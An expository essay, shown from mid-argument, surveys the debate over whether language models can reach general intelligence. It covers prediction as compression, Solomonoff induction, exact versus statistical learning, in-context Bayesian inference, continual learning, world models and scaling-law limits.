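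They define AGI as robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and name judgement, error correction and reliable generalisation among its core components. An observer could test for all of these, which suggests what further evidence they might accept. The tests could vary the quality of the evidence and check whether a model's confidence changes with it, change the goal halfway through a task, or introduce a mistake and see whether the model finds it. They would have to be new, so that developers could not have trained on them, and the results would have to hold up in ordinary use. Researchers could also look inside the network for the procedure that produces its answers.

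Quattrociocchi and colleagues define AGI only by what a system can do and how dependably it does it. If a language model met that definition, calling it a statistical approximation would describe how it came about and would not be a reason to deny that it was AGI. The preprint of the same argument is titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, which suggests a more sweeping position than the definition supports, in which no performance would count because the system remains a statistical approximation.

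## The case that prediction forces a model to learn abstractions

Researchers who disagree with the critics accept that training fits a network to statistical patterns, but they think the critics underestimate what a good fit requires. The people who wrote the training text were adding numbers, following grammar and describing a world that obeys laws. These researchers argue that a network must learn the rules behind the text to predict it well enough, because no collection of stored phrases would predict it as well. The most precise version of the argument treats prediction as a form of compression.

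### Better predictions make shorter codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible, and the receiver has a copy of the same language model. They can use a method called arithmetic coding. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. She keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The final piece is as wide as the product of all the probabilities, and the narrower it is, the more bits she needs to write down a number that falls inside it. The receiver makes the same divisions with the same model and recovers the text from that number. For a model $\rho$, the length of the code in bits is, apart from a small constant,

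$$-\log_2 \rho(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 \rho(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This is the training loss, summed instead of averaged and measured in bits. A token takes 2 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, and about 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9, so anything that lowers the loss shortens the code. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review a series of their own studies and conclude that training on rich data pushes a network towards the algorithms that generated the data, which they say goes far beyond "statistical matching".

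### What a table costs and what a rule costs

Addition shows why a short code might have to contain a rule. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 000 to 999. Their sums run up to 1,998, so each takes 11 bits, and a table of all the answers takes some 11 million bits. Column addition needs a much smaller table, with one entry for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. That makes $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ entries, each holding a digit and a new carry, which fit in 5 bits. The whole table takes about 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to work from right to left. To add 278 and 356, we look up 8, 6 and no carry, write 4 and carry 1, then look up 7, 5 and the carry, and continue until we reach 634. The same table and instruction work for numbers of any length.

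According to the minimum description length principle, as *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* states it, the best model minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the model. Which model is best therefore depends on how much data there is. If a text contains only 50 sums, writing out the answers takes 550 bits, which is fewer than describing the rule takes. Beyond roughly 90 sums, the rule takes fewer bits than the answers, and the difference grows with every new sum.

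The training loss, however, counts only the second of the two lengths, so it doesn't penalise a network for storing a huge table in its weights. Part of the answer is that a table doesn't help with sums the network hasn't seen. Suppose the network sees each sum once and has to predict the answer before training on it. If it only stores answers, its loss stays at about 11 bits per new sum however long it trains, whereas if it learns how to carry, its loss on later sums is almost zero. The total of these losses is the length of a code for the whole text. The code doesn't need to include the weights, because the receiver can start from the same untrained network and train it in step with the sender. So when most of the training text is new to the network, a low total loss requires the network to learn something that works on new cases.

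### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that takes this reasoning to its limit. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives the shorter ones more weight. If $U$ is a universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, the probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

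Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol $a$, the predictor computes $M(xa)/M(x)$. The Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Changing the computer or programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, although that constant can matter for short sequences.

Suppose a deterministic program of $N$ bits produces an endless string of 0s and 1s, and we always predict the symbol with more weight behind it. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of $2^{-N}$, so we can make at most $N$ mistakes. For random sources, Solomonoff proved that the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $\mu$ is the true source. If such a learner were given an endless,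 orderly list of correct sums, it would soon stop making mistakes, even on numbers far longer than any it had seen.

Nobody can build this predictor, because some programs run forever without producing anything and there is no general method for identifying them. But training on many different sources pushes a network in the same direction. If source $\tau$ supplies a share $\psi(\tau)$ of the training sequences, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is

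$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. In words, it works out from the text so far how probable each source is, then averages the sources' predictions accordingly. With the bag of two biased coins from the previous section, it would predict heads at close to 90% after three heads in a row. Genewein and colleagues regard in-context learning as a consequence of this formula, since a network with fixed weights can approach the minimum only if it identifies the current task from the prompt.

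Small networks can learn to make Bayesian predictions in some cases. Genewein and colleagues report that networks trained on coin tosses matched the exact calculation, and that the networks' internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. When the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments, the networks came within about 0.01 nats of the exact algorithm over 256 tosses. Large language models match Bayesian prediction less closely. The same review cites a study that found they systematically violate a property that any Bayesian predictor must have on data whose order doesn't matter.

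### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used a far broader family of tasks than coin tosses. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained transformers and other networks to predict the output in sequences of up to 256 symbols. If the programs had no limits on length or running time, an unlimited network trained perfectly on their output would, in theory, become Solomonoff's predictor.

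Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder for all of them to predict. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on algorithmic tasks that were not in their training data, such as reversing a string. Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extended the approach to real data and found that a network pretrained this way learned faster and generalised better in later training on a real task.

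Most random programs do nothing interesting, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to write the programs. Both networks start out random. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program that just prints random bytes would score highly. They instead rewarded programs that would move the learner's weights in the direction they had recently been moving, which favours structure the learner can build on. The generator produced the Fibonacci sequence and powers of 3 within a few hundred rounds, while the researchers found neither among 164 million randomly drawn programs.

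The learner never trained on natural data, though the researchers used its loss on English text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its loss on text, code, images, melodies and speech fell predictably as they trained it with more computing power. Training on random programs without the adaptive generator gave much slower progress. The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in the prompt. When the task was to add two numbers, it first guessed the most common symbols, and after a few examples it tried copying earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and by eight the upper half as well.

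This is good evidence that some of what helps predict English isn't specific to English, since a network with no English to memorise had learned some of it. It is weaker evidence about abstraction at the level AGI needs, because all the networks had under 25 million weights and Cowsik and colleagues expect regularities such as copying and nesting to account for much of the transfer. They also stress that no amount of such training supplies facts about the world.

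A similar result holds for full-sized language models. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. But these figures leave out the size of the model, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the test data came to one gigabyte. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large models compress worse than standard programs once the models' own size is counted. Networks of up to 20 million weights could compete with those programs even with their size counted, but only on the kinds of data they had trained on. Counting the whole model puts large models at a disadvantage, because the same 140 gigabytes would also compress everything else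 the model predicts well. Even so, nobody has yet shown a network that compresses well with its own size counted and also transfers to new kinds of data.

### Abstractions that come with the language

A learner that sees only sums must discover carrying, but a language model also reads textbooks that explain it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language is a store of abstractions built up over many generations. Very few people could have invented number words, but nearly every child who hears them learns them. Adults who grow up without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society where everyone else counts. Earlier speakers have already done much of the search for short descriptions that compression requires, and a learner finds the results in the vocabulary. Lupyan and colleagues conclude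 that a powerful enough system, forced to predict the next word, will learn a model of "the world through human eyes".

Most of Lupyan and colleagues' evidence concerns people. Disrupting people's use of language during an experiment makes it harder for them to learn rules. Some people with language impairments after a stroke have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires attending to one property and ignoring the rest. However, neuroscientists have found that the brain's language areas are not active during tasks such as arithmetic, and infer that thought is independent of language. Lupyan and colleagues reply that a skill can use a separate part of the adult brain and still have depended on language while it developed. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how much language helps a transformer, which is trained on orders of magnitude more text than any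 person encounters.

They propose to test this by comparing networks trained on language with networks trained on other data. They predict that the networks trained on other data will struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds. The self-play networks learned to reverse strings and add small numbers without any language, but those tasks are too simple to count against the prediction.

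If the argument from language is right, training on text makes a general rule easier for a model to find, but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. A network could learn to reproduce a textbook's explanation of carrying and still add by some other method. To find out, researchers would have to test it on sums that the other method gets wrong.

### The claim that present models already qualify

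Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks go furthest in their *Nature* commentary of February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are already artificial systems with general intelligence. They directly address the objection that language models only learn correlations. The blog post *To what extent is it true that "All intelligence..."* questions a line it connects with the commentary, that all intelligence "must extract structure from correlational data". Chen and colleagues also call language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality", which is close to Lupyan and colleagues' argument.

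Chen and colleagues base their case on performance. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models meet the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

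Salvaggio objects that this standard is functionalist and circular. Engineers built language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so such text can't be evidence of thought. The objection is strong against the conversational tier but much weaker against a correct proof or a working program, because a proof or program can look right and still be wrong. Salvaggio himself allows that "code runs or doesn't run". He also argues that language "compresses without knowledge" and that the reader supplies the understanding, but this argument, like the stochastic-parrot one, is about understanding rather than the ability to solve new problems.

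*Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the commentary switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. The difference matters under definitions such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which also requires long-term memory.

A functionalist also has reason to want more evidence than a list of achievements. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that different processes can give the same results on a test but different results elsewhere. High scores alone don't show whether a model has found the short rules expected under the compression argument or something that only matches their results on most problems.

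### A patchwork that predicts almost as well

The compression argument describes the best possible predictor, and training may produce a much worse one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that minimising the loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights leads to optimal compression. The result holds only at the global minimum and in the limit of infinitely complex tasks, and real training guarantees neither condition.

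The blog post *Solomonoff Prior and the Inductive Limits of Deep Learning* goes much further, concluding that deep learning will never reach AGI. It argues that since nobody can compute Solomonoff's weights, any real learner must rely on a narrower bias, and one can construct environments that defeat it. But this is true of any learner that a computer could simulate, so the argument also rules out human intelligence unless human brains can't be simulated.

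A more serious difficulty is that a rough method can be nearly as accurate as the exact rule. A network could add by looking at each column and the one to its right, carrying 1 whenever the digits on the right add up to 10 or more. This method fails only when those digits add up to 9 and also receive a carry. It gives 900 instead of 1,000 for 445 + 555, but it is right for 91% of randomly chosen pairs of three-digit numbers.

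If the network hedges whenever a 9 appears, its loss is only about 0.2 bits per sum higher than with exact addition, while the loss of a network that has learned nothing about addition is nearly 11 bits higher. The rough method therefore achieves about 98% of the possible reduction in loss. If one sum turns up in every 10,000 tokens, learning to carry properly would lower the average loss by just 0.00002 bits per token. The rough method is no shorter to describe than the exact one, but it can treat all columns at once, whereas in ordinary column addition a carry may have to pass through every column in turn. It is right about 65% of the time on ten-digit numbers and about 40% on twenty-digit numbers.

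Testing a model on unseen cases doesn't necessarily expose this, because a patchwork of local rules can answer cases it has never seen. Genewein and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to reproduce a chess engine's evaluations of 530 million positions. It then played strongly without any explicit search and solved difficult puzzles that were not in its training data. That rules out a stored table. It leaves open whether the network had learned something like looking ahead or a very large set of local rules, and a gap to the engine remained. (Researchers who look inside trained networks have found both kinds of procedure.)

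Grau-Moya and colleagues found a clearer failure in the experiments already described. An exact optimal algorithm exists for predicting one family of random sources, and their largest transformer matched its predictions almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols the transformer failed badly, although the exact algorithm works at any length. An older type of network that reads one symbol at a time did better at this length, so the cause was probably how transformers encode position, not the training objective. Still, the transformer had reached essentially the lowest possible loss on its training distribution without learning the general algorithm.

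Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show mathematically how far a good average can hide a bad case. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which a predictor's expected loss on a whole sequence exceeds the ideal, and let $w$ be the share of a particular environment in training. Averaged over all environments, the extra squared error is at most $\eta \ln 2$. In that one environment, the total error can be of the order of

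$$\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $w$ at one in a million, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. This can happen if we alter an ideal predictor of 0s and 1s so that, after an opening that occurs in one sequence out of a million, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,000 steps. The added loss is at most 10,000 bits in one sequence out of a million, or 0.01 bits on average, but in an environment that always starts with that opening, the predictor is useless for 10,000 steps.

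The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but training may well not produce them. Li and Teng's remedy is to raise a neglected family of tasks to 1% of the training data. If $\eta$ stays the same, this lowers the bound on the extra error, averaged over that family, from the order of 10,000 to the order of 10. For tasks that somebody can name in advance, the obstacle is therefore the expense of adding the data. For other tasks, developers could train on random programs, which give every computable task some weight. But a rule that takes 100 bits to state gets a weight of only about $2^{-100}$, and at that size the bound is uninformative unless $\eta$ is almost exactly zero. Whether a network learns the rule anyway depends on which predictor training favours among the many with nearly the same loss.

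## The case that the network could do it but present training does not

A third group of researchers accept that a neural network could carry out general rules, but they think present training methods keep language models from learning them. They disagree about what the training lacks. Some want it to aim for correctness on every input, while others want systems that learn from far fewer examples, keep learning after release, or learn from the physical world. The physicists in this group argue that more of the same training would make the models better but would require more resources than anyone could provide.

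### Right on average and right every time

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, blame the goal of training. Let $\ell((x,y),\theta)$ be the loss when a model with weights $\theta$ meets an input $x$ with answer $y$. Statistical learning tries to minimise the average loss over a distribution $\mu$ of inputs and answers:

$$L_\mu(\theta) = E_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,[\ell((x,y),\theta)].$$

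Exact learning, a concept from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, tries to minimise the loss on the worst input:

$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x}\; E_{y \mid x}\,[\ell((x,y),\theta)].$$

Suppose every input has one right answer, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss is then the error rate, and the worst-case loss is 0 if the model gets every input right and 1 if it gets any wrong.

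György and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rules for comparing binary numbers. Suppose the numbers have ten digits, so they run from 0 to 1,023. The model should answer yes if the first number is at least as large as the second. A model that has learned "larger than" instead is always wrong when the two are equal, as with 5 and 5, and right otherwise. Only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs are ties, so the model is right on 99.9% of pairs even though it has learned the wrong rule.

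Random examples are an inefficient way to correct this. If two rules disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, György and colleagues prove that any learner given fewer than $1/(2p)$ random examples has at least a ¼ probability of failing on at least one of the rules when that rule is the correct one. Both rules fit the data perfectly until a tie appears. The threshold is only 512 examples for ten-digit numbers, but about 560 trillion for fifty-digit numbers.

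György and colleagues show that learners with certain symmetries cannot favour the right rule. If we swap all the 0s and 1s in both numbers, their order reverses, and if we also swap yes and no, "at least as large" becomes "larger than". A transformer that starts training with no preference between tokens or between answers therefore has no preference between these rules either. A pretrained language model is in a better position because its training text includes explanations of what "at least" means. The theorem is a good argument against learning rules from random examples alone, but it doesn't cover a model that has already learned something relevant.

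One remedy is to choose the training examples carefully. A single tie is enough to tell the two rules above apart. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier, a simple type of learner, can learn any rule of this type on $d$ binary digits from at most $2d+2$ well-chosen examples, or 42 for a pair of ten-digit numbers. The right examples depend on the learner, though, and György and colleagues expect a multilayer network to do very poorly with so few.

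They also propose teaching the steps of a procedure as well as its results. They trained one version of a transformer on answers alone and another on worked solutions, using small logic problems made up of rules such as "if frail then grumpy", some facts, and a query. They then tested both versions on the same kind of problem drawn from a different distribution. The version trained on worked solutions scored 100% on the original distribution and 99.9% on the new one, much better than the version trained on answers alone, though by the strict standard it had still not learned the rule.

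György and colleagues also cite a demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck (2023) of the difference between what a network can do and what training finds. A researcher can set a transformer's weights so that it solves a particular logical problem exactly, but further training on examples of that problem, with next-token prediction, can then move the weights away from that exact solution.

It is less clear whether general intelligence requires exactness, since people make mistakes too. If a system slips at random on 0.1% of attempts, taking the majority answer from three independent attempts reduces the error rate to about three in a million. If it has learned "larger than" when it should have learned "at least as large", all three attempts give the same wrong answer to every tie. A wrong rule is therefore more serious than a random slip, but a person can also hold one for years without anybody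 doubting their intelligence.

György and colleagues concede that present methods might gradually remove the mistakes that matter in practice, but they argue that as people give AI systems more power to act, even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable if they could be catastrophic. This is a strong reason to want exact learning in a system that controls something dangerous, but it doesn't show that a system without exact learning would fall short of human-level intelligence.

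### Skill and the experience it took

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measuring skill, even perfect skill, misses what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His full definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from the old. In a much simplified form, it is

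$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

By this definition, a system that reaches a given standard at a new card game after ten games is more intelligent than one that starts with the same knowledge and needs ten million. A pocket calculator never makes a mistake in its sums but has no intelligence, because it cannot learn a new skill.

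Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. In one, we judge how similar things are on a continuous scale, as when we recognise a face in poor light. In the other, we find an exact structure that two cases share, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same thing. He thinks deep learning is good at the first and weak at the second, and he wants to add a search over programs. The system would generate candidate programs, run each on the few examples it has, and keep those that reproduce them.

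Searching for a program is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, five-step programs. If a neural network can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ remain. Pattern matching makes the search feasible, and running a candidate program checks whether it works. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to develop this combination of pattern matching and program search.

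When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, he called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks, though not AGI. He suggested that it worked by searching over chains of thought, which function as programs written in ordinary language. If so, developers had already found part of his remedy while still using language models. He also offered a practical test, by which AI counts as AGI once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

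His definition is harder to apply to a language model than to a card player. Suppose a model learns an invented game from three examples in its prompt. It looks very efficient if we count only those examples, but very inefficient if we also count the trillions of words it trained on. People present a similar problem, because evolution and childhood prepared them too. A fair comparison needs an agreed way to count this preparation. Without one, the claim that language models learn inefficiently depends partly on what we choose to count.

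### Bayesian wind tunnels

How well a network learns within a prompt is easier to measure when we can calculate the ideal answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces tasks designed for this, called Bayesian wind tunnels. In each task, Bayes' rule gives the exact probabilities at every step, and there are far too many cases for a network to memorise.

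One task used random one-to-one mappings between 20 symbols. A transformer with 2.67 million weights saw some pairs from a new mapping and had to predict the partner of another symbol. After 12 pairs, eight partners remain, so an ideal predictor gives each a probability of ⅛, for an uncertainty of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Across 2,000 mappings held out from training, the network's uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings, so the network wasn't recalling them. But the task is easier than the number of mappings might make it seem, because a network only has to track which partners are taken and spread the probability evenly over the rest.

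Another task is more demanding. A hidden process moves at random between five states and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives the relevant probabilities at the start and has to keep track of where the process might be. If $b_{t-1}(s')$ is the probability that it was in state $s'$ one step earlier, the correct update after seeing symbol $o_t$ is

$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s')\, b_{t-1}(s').$$

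The network was trained on sequences of 20 steps, and at that length its uncertainty matched the ideal to within 0.000075 bits. At 50 steps the error was 0.029 bits, still small but nearly 400 times larger. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the network had learned a general procedure, not one tied to the training length, because the error grows smoothly with no jump at step 20. A network of similar size without attention was wrong by about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

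In each of these tasks, the kind of rule is fixed. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) required the network to infer the kind of rule as well. In one experiment, each sequence used the numbers 0 to 15 and followed either an arbitrary one-to-one mapping or a shift, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round from 15 to 0. If three pairs all fit one shift, their probability is $1/16$ under the shift hypothesis and $1/(16 \times 15 \times 14)$ under an arbitrary mapping. The ratio is 210, so if the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability of a shift is now $210/211$, or about 99.5%. A small transformer learned to approximate this inference, and its uncertainty was off by an average of 0.12 bits.

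Dalal and colleagues then changed which symbol stood for which number for each sequence and put a key at the start that gave the order. The key contained all the information needed, but the transformer failed completely, with an error of 1.28 bits. Making it 112 times larger, with 316 million weights, did not help. The network did well with unfamiliar symbols when each one kept the same meaning throughout training. It could therefore learn shifts over any fixed set of symbols but could not apply the idea to an order it had just been given. A child who knows how to move three places along a list can do so with a new list.

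The network did much better with swaps, a kind of rule in which applying the mapping twice returns the original symbol, so if K goes to D, then D goes to K. It came within 0.01 bits of the ideal even when the symbols changed meaning every time. So a small transformer, trained only to predict, learned one rule that holds whatever the symbols are but failed to learn another.

Dalal and colleagues traced the failure to combining two steps. A model trained only to read the key scored 100%, while one that had to read the key and then do the arithmetic scored 18.6%; guessing would score about 6%. Both had to answer immediately. Writing out the steps made a large difference in György and colleagues' logic experiment, so it would be worth testing whether it helps here too. On the same tasks, leading language models behaved in a roughly Bayesian way, but with about 55 times the error of the specially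 trained transformer. The researchers call that comparison directional, because they could see only some of the language models' output probabilities.

### Weights that stop changing

Misra does not conclude from these results that language models are close to AGI. In an interview published by the investment firm a16z, he argues that AGI needs two further abilities: to keep learning after training and to understand cause and effect. Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarises his reasoning. A language model updates its predictions during a conversation but keeps nothing for the next one, because its weights no longer change. Misra also thinks deep learning mostly captures association, and points to Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about interventions as the right structure for the next step.

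In-context learning makes up for fixed weights while a conversation lasts. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares what happens afterwards to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has vast knowledge in its weights and can hold hundreds of pages in its prompt, but nothing moves from the prompt to the weights. An assistant can partly get round this by saving notes and reading them next time. This works well for facts, such as a user's address, but less well for skills that improve with practice, because the model has to reconstruct the skill from its notes each time.

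Developers could continue training a model while people use it, but new training can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has two weights, both set to 1, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so it correctly answers 2 for the input $(1,1)$. If we then train it to answer 3 for the input $(1,0)$, only $w_1$ changes, because $x_2$ is zero. Once $w_1$ has risen to 3, the network answers 4 for $(1,1)$ instead of 2.

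Weights of $3$ and $-1$ would get both answers right, and training on both examples together would find them. The network forgets here because it trains on one task without the other. Developers can mix old data with new, but repeating enough old data to protect everything a large model has learned takes a lot of compute, and updating the weights separately for each user would multiply the compute needed.

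*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods that update the weights may be closer than most people assume, which could make the path to AGI shorter than expected. The forecast depends on those methods working at scale and on no other major obstacle turning up. If they work, they would remove one of Misra's two objections without replacing the transformer. They wouldn't by themselves make a model learn the right rule, since a model that keeps training on unrepresentative examples can keep learning "larger than" when the right rule is "at least as large as".

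### Predicting the world instead of text

Some well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they doubt that better training of language models will be enough. An article in the AI publication Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes several of their projects. Before he left as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn how the world works from sights and sounds and can then predict the effects of their own actions.

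LeCun objects in particular to predicting raw data. A model that has to predict every pixel of a video of a street spends effort on the exact movement of each leaf. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns the observed part $x$ and the missing part $y$ into vectors and predicts one vector from the other. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert^2,$$

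where $f$ produces the vectors and $g$ makes the prediction. The network can then leave the leaves out of the vector altogether. This creates a new problem, because the loss is also zero if $f$ turns everything into the same vector and $g$ simply returns it, so the training has to prevent that. According to the Transformer article, a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects on command that it had not seen before.

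V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so LeCun's proposal is compatible with the idea that the network could learn general rules. The proposal mostly changes what the network predicts and what data it learns from.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that is giving way to a new age of research. He has said in interviews that present models generalise far worse than people, and he regards the gap as fundamental. Chollet makes a similar complaint. Sutskever has published little about his remedy. Other researchers are pursuing reinforcement learning without human text, or combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

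The Transformer article illustrates the complaint with driving. Its author passed her driving test after about 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. But the 50 hours leave out the years she had already spent learning how objects and people move. Waymo's system is also not a language model and already learns from experience on the road. The comparison therefore suggests that inefficient learning is a problem for much of deep learning, and that replacing text with experience will not automatically solve it.

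The main reply to these researchers is that scaling keeps working. According to the same article, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and language models might reach AGI before any alternative does. Both sides could be right, since a method can be inefficient and still reach AGI first.

### The price of another factor of ten

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that making language models reliable enough for science would cost too much. They start from a 2020 study by OpenAI, which found that the loss falls as a power of the resources:

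$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computing, and $N_c$ is a constant. To divide the loss by $r$, we have to multiply $N$ by $r^{1/\alpha}$. Coveney and Succi compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a method that estimates quantities by random sampling and that scientists already regard as expensive.

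| Exponent $\alpha$ | Resources to halve the loss | Resources to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Monte Carlo) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 (a generous figure for language models) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 (computing, in the 2020 study) | about 1 million times | $10^{20}$ times |

Coveney and Succi calculate that if the amount of data doubled every year, a quantity proportional to the 0.1 power of that amount would take ten years to double. They recommend more effort to understand the structure of problems, and using language models to propose ideas that other parts of a system check.

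The arithmetic is right, but it describes the loss, which is a poor measure of reliability. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word is often harmless. And in the earlier addition example, learning to carry properly hardly changed the average loss but made long sums far more reliable.

The loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a story mentions a coin toss, even an ideal model cannot know whether the next word is "heads" or "tails". Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, consider this objection and conclude that it changes nothing, since with a floor the total loss falls even more slowly at large scales. But the total is the wrong thing to measure if part of it is unavoidable. Take their formula with an exponent of ⅓ and a floor of 0.1:

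$$L(N) = 0.1 + 0.9\,N^{-1/3}.$$

Raising $N$ from a thousand to a million lowers the total only from 0.19 to 0.109, but it cuts the avoidable part from 0.09 to 0.009. A tenfold improvement in the avoidable part therefore takes 1,000 times the resources, not 10 billion times. If a developer has to enlarge both the data and the network by that factor, the computing grows roughly a million times. That is still a very large increase, but far smaller than Coveney and Succi's figures.

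*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers another reply, that small gains in accuracy have large effects on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot recover from mistakes, it has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times longer. This answers people who infer from flat benchmark scores that progress has stopped, but it does not answer Coveney and Succi. Going from 99% to 99.9% means cutting the error to a tenth, which they think would take more resources than anyone has.

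Better algorithms might make it feasible. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* objects that a year of algorithmic progress cuts the required computing by a factor of about 3 but does not change the exponent, so improving quality still takes enormous increases in resources. But a factor of 3 every year would compound to about 10 billion in 21 years. It is uncertain whether that rate could continue for so long, but today's estimate of the computing needed for a tenfold improvement is not a fixed limit.

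Coveney and Succi's argument is therefore about the resources that training needs, and it assumes that developers go on scaling the same kind of training. It is no reason to think that suitable weights don't exist or that another method couldn't find them with modest resources. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, claims instead that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed. This is partly because of missing context. If someone asks for "a table on Friday" without giving a time, the model can't learn which time they want from any amount of training. A human assistant would have the same problem and would ask for the time.

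## Whether a transformer can represent a general rule

People who blame the training assume that a transformer with the right weights could carry out general rules. This is a mathematical question, and theorems answer much of it. The answer depends mainly on whether the network must reply immediately or can write out intermediate steps first.

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem has an exact form for networks with a single hidden layer. Let $\sigma$ be a continuous function that is not a polynomial, such as relu. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs, and any margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$, there are matrices $A$ and $C$ and a vector $b$ such that

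$$\lVert f(x) - C\,\sigma(Ax+b) \rVert < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

Suppose we want a network to square numbers between 0 and 10. Ten relu units can do this roughly:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2) + \dots + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-9).$$

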